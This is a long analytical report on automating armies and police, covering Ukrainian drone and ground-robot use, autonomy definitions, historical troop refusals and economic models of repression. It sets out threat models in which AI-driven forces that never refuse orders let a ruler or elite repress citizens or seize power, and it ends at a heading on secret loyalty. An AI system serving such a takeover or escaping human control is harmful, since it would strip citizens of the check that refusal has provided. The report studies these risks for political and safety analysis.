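# Automated armies and police: loss of human control, nuclear deterrence and the risk of mass violence

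## How armed force depends on people, and how far machines have replaced them

Automated armies and police are armed forces in which AI systems and robots do work that soldiers and police officers once did. Several states have automated parts of such a force, but none has automated a whole one. The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has sped up automation more than any peacetime programme. People approach the subject from political theory, military affairs and AI safety. Some worry about who could seize power with such a force, and others about whether anyone would stay in control of it or how many people it would kill.

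In this report, coercion means making people comply by force or the threat of force. It includes a tax collector who can send bailiffs, but not an employer who threatens to sack somebody, however frightening that is, because the employer isn't threatening force. Withholding food is a harder case, but it becomes coercion once armed people stop the hungry from leaving or finding food elsewhere.

A state's security forces are its military, police, border guards, prison staff and armed intelligence services. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its successful claim to a monopoly on legitimate physical force within a territory. Every state has burglars and gangs, but it holds a monopoly in this sense if it decides who else may use force and can usually enforce that decision, which requires staff.

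### Why coercion takes so many people

David Hume observed in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always outnumber those who govern them. A sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, Hume wrote, but he had to persuade his own guards that obedience was right or worth their while.

A dictator needs more than guards to lock up one critic. An informer or a records clerk has to supply the address, several officers have to go there, and a jailer has to keep the door shut. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one guard post around the clock takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks, even if nobody falls ill. Ten posts take more than forty people, who need wages, food, uniforms and a commander. The money comes from taxpayers, who have to produce something worth taxing. Any of these people can be slow, careless, bribable or unwilling.

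Armed force requires many more people in war. When an American F-15E with a crew of two went down over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026, the rescue took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The paper uses the episode to explain why armies want robots at the front. The rescue also shows how much two people in a cockpit depend on the cooperation of others.

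This dependence gives subordinates some power over rulers. Refusal here means soldiers or police declining to carry out orders, by standing aside, changing sides or mutinying, as troops have done in several revolutions. This power is limited because a ruler may need far fewer people than a majority. A small, well-paid force can hold down a large population that has no way to act together. A ruler can also shift the dependence to other people by replacing local troops with foreign ones, or taxes with oil revenue.

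Unneeded labour would remove much of that dependence. Labour is unneeded when machines do all the work that matters to the economy and the state more cheaply than people can. Oil states come close in how they raise revenue, because a government that sells oil can do without most taxes. They don't meet the full definition because people still drill, build, nurse and stand guard there, and machines do not do all of that work more cheaply.

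Machine forces are armed forces or police in which AI systems and robots do most of the work that soldiers and officers did. A country could have machine forces while its farms and factories still ran on human labour, or it could automate its economy and keep a human army out of caution. Arguments about the future often assume both machine forces and an automated economy, but the two assumptions should be examined separately.

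### One drone strike, with fewer and fewer human decisions

A first-person-view drone is a small aircraft that its pilot steers using the picture from its camera. According to CSIS, a typical strike with these drones, such as one on a truck behind the front, takes three to six people. The team consists of a pilot for each drone, an operator who monitors the sensors and enemy jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack.

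When a drone is flown by remote control, people make every important decision. They choose where to look, identify a truck as the enemy's, decide to hit it and steer the drone until impact. The weak point is the radio link. If jamming or a hill cuts it off, the drone drifts away or falls.

Terminal guidance was the first remedy to spread. Defense One (2026) described one Ukrainian product, the TFL-1 module, which lets a drone finish its attack alone after a human has selected the target. If the link is dead, nobody can make the drone swerve away because a child has walked up to the truck. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar found that one or two drones with AI guidance can often do what otherwise took eight or nine. Official American terminology still classes such a drone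 as "semi-autonomous", with a human "in the loop", because a person picked the target. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, places fire-and-forget missiles in the same class.

Supervised autonomy removes more of the human role. Software searches the area, classifies the truck as a target and begins the attack, while an operator watches and can halt it. Nobody has to decide to strike the truck, and the operator's veto is useful only if there is enough time to use it. The Cipher Brief defends supervised autonomy for air defence, arguing that when many drones are incoming, waiting for a human to approve each shot may lead to more deaths than it prevents. That is a good argument for shooting at drones, but it applies poorly to shooting at people, because a wrong shot kills someone.

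Full autonomy also removes the human veto. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People still decide to launch it, and they decide where, when and against what kind of target, but they make these decisions earlier and in more general terms. Instead of choosing to attack "that truck", they approve attacks on "any military truck in this area before noon".

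Real weapons can be hard to classify under these definitions. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, described a Swedish drone that chose what to hit but relied on a map that a human had drawn. The map narrowed the choice but left the final selection to software, so under the definition above the drone is an autonomous weapon, though one operating within limits set by the map. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* presents a harder case. A commander sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which American rules allow a semi-autonomous weapon to attack as a "specific target group". Twenty minutes later the formation has scattered, and the swarm hunts single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether a human has still chosen those targets.

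Whether a weapon attacks on its own depends as much on permission as on engineering. The Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run a whole mission under supervision, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. As Just Security points out, the maker and the military have chosen to run a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human operators to restrain rulers, because an order can remove a restraint that exists by policy, perhaps through a software update and without anyone building a new weapon.

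### The weapon, the command staff and the supply chain

So far this concerns the weapon. An army also consists of headquarters and supply columns, and automation reaches these at different speeds.

Staff officers gather reports, work out where everyone is, match targets to weapons and stop units from shooting at each other. Ukraine has moved much of this work into Delta, a system that volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map. According to CSIS, Delta now combines drone video, satellite pictures, acoustic sensors, intercepted signals and messages that civilians send through a chatbot when they spot Russian troops. The chatbot automates only part of the reporting, since software now collects the tips that an officer used to collect, but civilians still supply them.

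In the United States the corresponding product is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal, permanently funded programme in March 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes contractors' command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces have used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. Just Security reports that in the Iran war AI was used to automate some steps before and after weapons were fired and to advise people on others.

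In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Matt Mande argue that governments should count such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can select targets and direct force without an operator, because the lethal choice is made in the software and the drone only carries it out. This seems right, but most armies will face a harder case, in which a human still approves the targets. Suppose the software recommends two hundred targets in a day and a commander approves each with a click. The commander has formally selected all two hundred, but may have exercised little judgment on each. Bondar and Mande warn that people cannot process the volume of data or keep the pace that unmanned warfare will demand.

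Headquarters automation is overshadowed by footage of exploding drones and deserves more attention. Many people on a military staff see an order before anyone carries it out. If machines replace thirty staff officers, the army loses thirty people who could have objected to an order or leaked it, even though soldiers at the front notice no difference.

Machines have replaced people most in supply, which most discussions leave until last. The last few kilometres to a Ukrainian trench are the deadliest part of the route because drones watch every track. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, explains that robots came into use on this stretch, between the last place a truck can safely reach and the soldiers who need water and batteries. In one unit, the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries. The 3rd Assault Brigade moved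 30 tons a month by robot in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead.

### Where automation stood in late 2026

In September 2026, Ukraine counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or put out of action for good, and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70 percent, to its drones. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, took these figures from the Ukrainian General Staff and the total in the title from the defence ministry. All of them are one side's counts of its enemy's losses. The ministry has video of each hit, which a state body reviews, a better check than most wartime counts get. But units earn points for verified kills and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

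Other figures measure drones' share of strikes rather than casualties. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September that drones make 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Drones' share of strikes can be higher than their share of casualties because a strike may hit a vehicle or an empty trench.

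These percentages don't measure autonomy, because they count piloted drones the same as autonomous ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a Russian prisoner who recalled, "On the battlefield I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier," but the soldiers were some kilometres back, looking at screens.

Present evidence suggests that very few drones work alone. The chief executive of Ark Robotics estimates that truly autonomous systems make up no more than 1 percent of the technology in combat. Bidochko repeats this figure, but it is a manufacturer's estimate and not based on a count. The Cipher Brief also describes full autonomy as rare and reports that AI is used mostly for terminal guidance, navigation through jamming and collision avoidance.

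The best-known exception is Russia's V2U, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and hit targets without an operator. Sources disagree about how to classify it. CSIS says in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is closest, but later says that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. CSIS may be using a stricter standard in the first passage, where it describes a machine that receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. A drone can fall well short of that standard and still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

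A drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claims that around mid-2024, near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar, a swarm of ten drones cut its communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human input into the final decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapon. The only source for the claim is one man in the industry. It is plausible because the components existed, but it is hard to check because drones that cut their own communications leave little evidence.

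Armed ground robots have moved from curiosity to regular use, still with people steering. Three episodes from 2026 give the range.

- A single robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days under remote control, according to Amir (2026), in *Not 300 but almost*.
- North of Dobropillya, in Donetsk region, operators with three aerial drones and two armed ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad, with no Ukrainian infantry nearby. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, told the story in September.
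- Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines with no soldiers among them, and Russian drones beat them, as Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in November.

The defeat is at least as informative as the successes. A robot may well defend a trench or surprise a few men in a farm building, but assaulting an alert enemy that has its own drones is much harder. AI helps with this work in limited ways. For example, the Lowy Institute describes cameras and software on Ukrainian robots that help operators detect people at longer range.

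Ukrainian ground robots do far more carrying than shooting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2 percent are combat. Ukrainian ground robots ran over 10,000 missions in April 2026, according to The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), and more than 25,000 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

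The United States is reorganising around the same technology. The Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a first working capability due by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also sets an early deadline for instructing the services on career fields in robotics, which suggests that the Pentagon doesn't expect its forces to run without people soon.

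Police automation is harder to quantify, and most of it is used for surveillance. Cameras, number-plate readers and face recognition do work that once required informers and plain-clothes officers. People still make the arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police officers arrested Robert Williams at his home after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Any of those officers could have questioned the match. Police rarely use robots to apply force. In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a robot, but officers drove the robot and decided to detonate the charge. San Francisco's supervisors voted in late 2022 to let police use robots to kill, then reversed the decision about a week later.

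Searching a flat or handcuffing someone would require a general-purpose robot, a machine that can do many physical tasks in places built for people. The ground robots at the Ukrainian front are vehicles that carry loads or a gun. Bidochko finds that they do best on repeatable missions with known routes and limited decisions, such as resupply and minelaying. An arrest is much less predictable, since the suspect may hide, plead or fight.

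### The work that people still do

The first job still left to people is operating the machines. Bidochko notes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. A ground robot moves at 15 kilometres an hour at most and may travel 15 to 20 kilometres through the zone that enemy drones cover, so one delivery can occupy a crew for hours. During that time, the crew switches between radio, satellite, cable and relay links as the enemy jams them. Ukrainian developers are working on software that lets one person supervise many vehicles, which would quickly reduce the number of operators needed.

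Ground robots also need people to repair them. One brigade reported losing two to five a day in late 2025. Rescuing one trapped soldier took seven robots, six of which were lost to Russian forces or the terrain. Keeping robots in service despite such losses depends on mechanics near the front, who also adapt the vehicles to local mud and rubble, and on more than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers with their workers and suppliers. Engineers still fit explosives by hand, and people load the robots and usually unload them at their destination.

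Defense One credits Ukraine's robots with holding territory and even retaking it, and the 45-day machine supports this for one position. But a front has thousands of positions, and people occupy most of them, which is why the robots have so much to deliver. Official ambitions vary. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, writes that Ukraine's emerging concept does not aim to replace soldiers, while Noone quotes a press release for a recent Ukrainian robot competition that asks designers to "maximise the automation of the front lines".

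Automation has changed how many people it takes to do a given amount of damage. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5 percent of military personnel but account for 35 percent of hits on enemy targets, according to *Сили безпілотних систем*, a report by Радіо Свобода, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. That is fourteen times their share of the headcount. The comparison overstates the drone crews' contribution, since the other 97.5 percent include the infantry, drivers, cooks and medics on whom the front depends. Even with a large allowance for that support, the figures bear on Hume's sultan, who would have fewer guards to persuade if a small corps could deliver a third of his army's striking power.

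Ruling a population is a different task from stopping an army. Near the front, almost anything that moves may be a target, and a machine only has to destroy it. A government that wants taxes, obedience or a working city has to tell one person from another, search, question, detain and feed people, and let most of them go about their business. Machines have advanced much further in killing than in this kind of work, which nothing in the Ukrainian record shows them doing.

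### No country has machine forces

By the definition above, no machine force exists anywhere. Ukraine comes closest in the share of damage that machines deliver, but people still do most of the steering, planning, loading, repairing and guarding. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million when it set up the group in late 2025, but for now the United States has only a plan for a headquarters.

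The arguments that follow assume different degrees of automation, from present levels to almost fully automated forces. The claim that an elite might turn on ordinary people assumes that it no longer needs their labour and that its forces are almost fully automated. One person could seize power with less automation, given enough obedient machines in the right places and remaining soldiers who were unable or unwilling to stop them. Comparisons of how many people would die under machine and human forces mostly concern machines that nobody has built, so the Ukrainian evidence can inform them only in part. The slow loss of human influence over armed institutions can begin at present levels of automation, in headquarters where software already proposes targets. Nuclear deterrence depends on whether one side could find and destroy the other's weapons, and on who decides to launch, so a country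 with an entirely human infantry could still face the whole of that problem. Governments and companies are already disputing who sets the limits on the military AI they have now.

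## When soldiers and police refuse orders

Since 1989, several rulers have lost power because their troops refused to fire on a crowd, and others have kept it because their troops obeyed. Soldiers and police also refuse in small ways all the time, by arriving late or ignoring what they see, but the effect of refusal is easiest to see when a government can no longer clear the streets without killing people.

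### Leipzig, Moscow and Cairo

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand reform. The government had assembled several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. Some of the militiamen stayed at home. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The acting party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, faced a far larger crowd than he had expected and got no clear instruction from Berlin. He pulled his forces back, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

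Nobody gave the soldiers in Leipzig a final order to shoot, although people often remember it as the night the soldiers refused. The officials who would have had to give the order lost their nerve first. Stephan and Chenoweth note in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article on protest campaigns, that in many of the 1989 revolutions civilians and bureaucrats may have changed sides while the security forces did not.

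Soviet officers balked at orders during the coup attempt of August 1991. On 18 August a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next day it sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters prepared an assault, but officers of the KGB's own Alpha commando unit were unwilling to carry it out, and the head of the air force opposed the coup. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the coup was over by 21 August. Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch lists the coup's leaders among those who failed because their troops would not fire. The officers who refused had an advantage that most soldiers lack, because an elected president was telling them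 that disobedience was lawful.

Egypt's generals took longer to choose a side. According to Barany (2011), in *The Role of the Military*, they hedged for two and a half weeks, while some army units detained and abused protesters and others let crowds fill Tahrir Square. After loyalists of President Hosni Mubarak attacked demonstrators on 2 February 2011, the generals concluded that he was endangering their own standing. They took control on 10 February, and he resigned the next day. They also despised Mubarak's son and likely successor, and resented a police and security apparatus that may have employed 1.4 million people. Barany adds that even if the generals had ordered troops to shoot, many conscripts would probably have disobeyed.

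The generals' refusal to kill for Mubarak was little sign of compassion, since they later proved willing to have people killed for a government of their own. In August 2013, a month after the army had removed Mubarak's elected successor, Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 people in a single day while clearing a protest camp in Cairo.

### Beijing, Bahrain and Syria

On 18 May 1989, Xu Qinxian, commander of China's elite 38th Group Army, received orders to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (Human Rights in China, 2025) gives the transcript of his court-martial, a video of which leaked in November 2025. Xu told his superiors that this was a mass political movement and called for a political solution, and that if they had to use force, the police should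 be enough. He asked how soldiers could carry out such a task when good and bad people were mixed together in the crowd. He said his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

Xu then telephoned the order to his unit, where he spoke to Wang Fuyi, the army's political commissar, a party official who shared command with him. Xu said that he would not lead the operation himself and left the others to decide who would. At his trial he said in his defence that he had passed the order on and had not obstructed the troops. He told the judge that the unit should obey, but that he was unwilling to take part as an individual.

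The prosecutors accused Xu of seriously interfering with the deployment, but he had delayed it very little. Other officers led the 38th Group Army, which did some of the worst killing on the western approach to the square. Xu's notes from the briefing mention 50,000 troops, so his superiors had plenty of other units. When crowds blocked the first columns, the leadership waited and brought in more. NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts that the army entered the capital about two weeks after martial law was declared and opened fire on 3 and 4 June. It killed at least hundreds of people. Xu got five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*, an article on the leaked video, calls relatively lenient.

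Xu's refusal kept him out of the operation, but the government needed only a phone call to get around it. To stop the operation, he would have had to persuade his officers, and perhaps other generals, to refuse too. China pairs commanders with commissars partly to prevent this.

Bahrain's rulers had less to fear from their soldiers in 2011. According to Barany, the army is a Sunni Muslim force that protects a Sunni royal family and elite in a country with a large Shia majority, and the monarchy hires some of its officers and sergeants from abroad. A thousand Saudi troops and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates came to help. The army put down the protests, and the king stayed in power.

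Syria's commanders had close ties to the ruler, as in Bahrain, but its ordinary soldiers came from the wider population, as in Egypt. Relatives and fellow Alawites of President Bashar al-Assad held the key commands, while most conscripts came from the Sunni majority. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but the elite units stayed loyal, and Assad reinforced them with militias, Lebanese and Iranian fighters and, from 2015, Russian aircraft. In December 2024 the army collapsed as rebels advanced, and Assad fled. By then the war had killed roughly half a million people.

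### Why some armies shoot

In all six Arab countries with serious bloodshed in 2011, Barany writes, the ruler ordered his forces to suppress the protests, with lethal force if necessary. He therefore rejects the popular account that the uprisings succeeded wherever rulers were unwilling to kill their citizens. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined, those of Libya and Yemen split, and those of Bahrain and Syria obeyed.

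The armies that held back also had guns. Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), separates the capacity to repress from the will to do it and finds that will decided almost every case. Shooting civilians ruins an army's reputation as defender of the nation, and it may break discipline if the protesters look like the recruits holding the rifles. The damage grows with the size of the crowd. Troops may fire on a few dozen armed militants with little harm to the army, but firing on thousands of peaceful people "carries the whiff of massacre", in Bellin's phrase.

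She argues that whether the generals accept such costs depends on what they stand to lose if the ruler falls. In an institutionalised army, officers rise by merit and have careers that will outlast the president. In a patrimonial army, they owe their posts to family, sect or cronyism, and a new government may ruin them. She explains the 1982 massacre at Hama this way, when forces led by the Syrian president's brother killed tens of thousands of people. By her account, she made this argument in 2004, seven years before the 2011 uprisings, and rated Egypt and Tunisia as more institutionalised than Syria, Libya, Yemen and the Gulf kingdoms. If so, her classification is much better evidence than one drawn up after the uprisings.

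Libya and Yemen fit the pattern less well, since their armies were patrimonial and still broke apart. Ties of family and tribe bind the officers who share them but give everyone else a reason to leave. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, took the families of unit commanders hostage, handed out cash and reportedly hired foreign mercenaries. Soldiers who stayed said their officers had told them they were fighting foreign-inspired terrorists, a lie that suggests Gaddafi thought his troops might refuse orders.

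Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, ranks an army's internal cohesion as the most important influence on how it responds to a revolution, and also stresses whether its soldiers are conscripts or volunteers. He lists seven uprisings that succeeded against conscript armies, from Serbia in 2000 to Egypt in 2011, and four that failed against professional ones: Burma, Zimbabwe, Iran and Bahrain. The pattern is suggestive, but Iran and Syria weaken it. Iran has conscription, although in 2009 it relied heavily on a volunteer militia to beat protesters. Syria, whose conscript army fought on for years, is not on the list. Barany warns that no model can replace detailed knowledge of a particular army.

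### What the numbers show about defections

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, nearly all of which sought to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede. They recorded each campaign once, in its peak year, and counted it as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

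They also recorded whether the security forces defected, defined as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders rather than ordinary desertion by individuals. Such defections occurred in about 52 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of the successful violent ones. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore succeeded without mass refusal by soldiers or police.

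Where defections occurred, nonviolent campaigns had odds of success 46 times higher, according to the article. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every ten failures, a success rate of 9 percent, those with defections would succeed 46 times for every ten failures, or 82 percent. The estimate rests on only 94 campaigns, and the article reports no significant effect for violent campaigns. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 book by the same researchers, gives a more modest figure, a 60 percent rise in the probability of success, according to a review in E-International Relations.

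There are good reasons to doubt that defections cause all of this. The data include defections up to the end of a campaign, and soldiers often abandon a government because they can see that it is about to fall. With one observation per campaign, the study cannot separate these defections from those that helped bring the government down, and Stephan and Chenoweth say that it does not establish causality. They also concede that the dataset omits movements that were crushed early, which inflates the success rate. They had expected peaceful methods to make defections more likely, but the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

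Conditions have also changed since the data end. Chenoweth reported in a 2020 essay that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Refusal may have become rarer, or governments may have become better at stopping protests before they grow large enough to make soldiers hesitate.

### What repression costs a ruler

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) offer a theory of when rulers shoot and when they give way. They divide society into a small elite, which holds legal power, and a mass of citizens, whose only power is to revolt. The citizens have this power only occasionally, when a slump or a lost war helps them to organise.

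An elite under threat can buy the citizens off, but they know the payments may stop once the danger has passed. It can make its promise of future payments believable by giving them the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves. It can also repress them, but that kills people and destroys property, may bring foreign sanctions and may fail. If the elite's promises are not credible and repression is too harmful or risky, it democratises. If it can neither satisfy the citizens nor repress them, it falls from power.

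In *Institutional Change and Democratization*, a lecture at MIT, Acemoglu (2019) models when citizens gain from revolution. Let θ be the elite's share of national income and μ the share of output that a revolution would destroy. Citizens receive 1 − θ of the income if they stay quiet, and all that is left, 1 − μ, if they revolt. They therefore gain from revolution when θ is greater than μ.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people with a total income of 10,000, ten rich people receive 500 each, so θ, the share of income going to the rich, is one half. The other ninety receive about 55.60 each. A revolution would destroy 45 percent of output and leave 5,500 for the ninety to share, or about 61.10 each. They would gain from a revolution, so the elite has to do something to prevent one.

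The elite could tax all incomes at 12.5 percent and share out the proceeds equally, 12.50 to each person. A rich person would pay 62.50 and get 12.50 back, a loss of 50, or 10 percent of income. Each poor person would end up with about 61.10, just enough to make revolution pointless. If repression costs 20 percent of income, it takes 100 from each rich person, so the elite concedes. If machines cut that cost to 2 percent, repression takes only 10 from each rich person, so the elite represses. Each poor person is then left with about 54.40, even though the poor are as numerous and as well organised as before. Any cost below 10 percent would have the same result.

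This example assumes that the threat of revolution is permanent, so the elite keeps paying. If citizens could threaten revolution only about one year in five, payments in those years alone would not satisfy them. The elite would have to either grant the vote, which would cost it 10 percent of income every year, or use repression, which would cost it something only in crisis years. If the elite cares about the future almost as much as the present, democracy is cheaper only when repression costs more than about 50 percent of income in a crisis year. As the cost of repression fell, rulers would therefore stop granting democracy well before repression was cheap enough to replace a handout.

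The risk that troops will refuse orders is part of the cost of repression, and probably a large part. In Acemoglu's version, a revolution leaves the elite with nothing, so a one-in-ten chance that the troops refuse and a revolution follows would cost the elite, on average, a tenth of everything it has. That equals the whole cost of the concession, before counting soldiers' pay. Forces that could not refuse would make repression more attractive even if they cost as much to run as human ones. But they would not stop other countries from imposing sanctions, or keep a factory owner's business going in a city under siege. The fall from 20 percent to 2 percent is assumed for the example, and nobody has measured the real figures.

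Acemoglu's lecture also mentions rival theories in which elites widen the vote to escape costly patronage politics, or because they profit from a better-educated workforce. An elite with either motive might concede even if repression were easy, although the second motive would disappear if elites no longer needed workers. In a separate paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that small concessions can look like weakness and invite larger demands, which pushes rulers towards either full democracy or force.

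### The army as a danger to its master

In Cairo the elite and its soldiers were separate parties, although the example treats them as one. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik, 2013) starts from this difference. When a dictator faces mass, organised and potentially violent opposition, only the military can defeat it, so its officers demand more independence and a say in policy. If he later breaks the bargain, they can use the forces that protected him to overthrow him.

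Svolik's model implies that military intervention is most likely when the population poses a moderate threat to the ruler, and his data on interventions support this. A ruler with little to fear from the population can keep the army small and weak. A ruler who faces a severe threat has to give the generals most of what they want, which leaves them little reason for a coup. When the threat is moderate, the ruler needs the army but is tempted to give the generals too little.

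Dictators have long tried to escape this problem by setting up rival services that watch one another and putting relatives in charge. Gaddafi had survived four attempts by fellow officers to remove him, so he kept the regular army short of resources and favoured paramilitary units under his family. In 2011 much of the regular army in the east deserted him. Even a hand-picked guard can turn against its ruler. Barany recalls that Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia built up an Imperial Guard loyal to him personally, but the Guard tried to overthrow him in December 1960.

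### Violence, work and coordination

Soldiers are not the only people who can refuse. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay on AI and political power, proposes a formula that covers civilians as well:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in how its state is run if and only if its members can act together and can either fight or withhold important work. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were scattered and illiterate, so they could not act together. Modern voters rarely threaten violence, but they can strike.

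The Soviet Union looks like a counterexample, because its people were literate, did all the work and had almost no say. Borretti answers that surveillance and censorship destroyed their ability to coordinate. Later events fit this quite well. After Gorbachev relaxed censorship, hundreds of thousands of Soviet miners went on strike in the summer of 1989 and won concessions. Poland is harder to fit, because its workers could coordinate and were still defeated by troops who obeyed orders. The trade union Solidarity had about ten million members in 1981 and had already shown that it could stop the economy, yet the army crushed it that December and kept it out of politics for years.

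Service economies pose a different problem. If leverage comes from work that matters, countries should become less free as people move from factories into services, but they mostly have not. Borretti replies that a few vital workers protect everyone else. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, he argues, but the remaining 20 percent can still paralyse the country. These percentages are misleading because statisticians count lorry drivers and dockers as service workers. His argument still works if it is about vital workers rather than industrial ones, since some service workers, such as hospital staff and train drivers, can cause harm within hours by striking. Borretti admits he dislikes his own argument because it is hard to falsify. On his account, a country could stay democratic until machines had taken over the last vital job, so the argument could not be tested before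 then.

The formula also helps explain what happened inside the armies. Xu commanded troops but had nobody to act with, while Egypt's generals acted together.

### How strong a check refusal has been

Most repression never reaches the point where a soldier could refuse an order. Dragu and Przeworski argue in *Preventive Repression* that authoritarian leaders stay in power mainly through specialised agencies that stop opponents from organising. Agents can exploit their position much as Svolik's generals do, but those who open letters or listen to phone calls do not have to face a crowd. East Germany governed this way for decades before the Leipzig protests of 1989.

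A ruler who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order, and datasets rarely capture this restraint. So refusal has probably prevented more killing than the list of mutinies suggests, especially in countries where conscripts come from the same neighborhoods as the protesters. It has done little where a government had other units to send, or where officers expected to fall with their ruler. It protects minorities least, because soldiers drawn from the majority have less reason to identify with the people they are told to shoot.

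## Forces that obey one person

A ruler who doubts his soldiers' loyalty could one day replace them with machines instead of foreigners or relatives. Campaigners and scholars warned of this when most military robots were still remote-controlled, and researchers on AI risk have since worked out how one person might use such forces to take over a country.

### Early warnings

In 2012 Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch, asked readers to imagine that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had drones that could track and kill protest leaders, or fire on any gathering of more than five people. Assad would then command "an army that will never refuse an order". Some people hoped to prevent this by programming weapons to follow the laws of war. Malinowski doubted that engineers could build an artificial conscience before others built the weapons, and said an unscrupulous government could turn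 it off anyway. His doubt about the engineers looks weaker now that language models can discuss the Geneva Conventions at length, but a government could still turn the conscience off.

The researcher Heather Roff made a fuller argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. She began with a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader stays in office by giving money, jobs or status to a winning coalition, the people whose support he needs. Roff argued that if autonomous weapons tied to surveillance could watch and threaten those people cheaply, the leader could frighten them instead of rewarding them, and the weapons themselves would need no wages. She expected autocrats to want such weapons for use at home more than against other states, and to buy them on the black market if necessary.

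Roff accepted the objection that every leader needs a bureaucracy, whose members want something in return. But she replied that all past systems of terror ran on corruptible, jealous and fickle human beings, so we can learn little from them about one that doesn't. Her reply applies better to the police than to anyone else. A ruler who no longer needs informers still needs people to run the power stations, and fear is a poor way to get skilled work out of them when he can't judge the work himself. She also conceded that people might eventually rise up, though a ruler with foreign aid or free resources could perhaps hold out, and others would copy him.

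A reader who commented on Roff's post described a scenario much closer to present technology. Riot-control robots might need human operators for years, but a government would need fewer operators than riot police. The operators could work unarmed in a handful of buildings, while software recorded every command and a few armed loyalists stood behind them. Since no officer would be at risk, the government could also use less lethal force and create fewer martyrs. Operators could still refuse orders, but they would be isolated and easy to detect.

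### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

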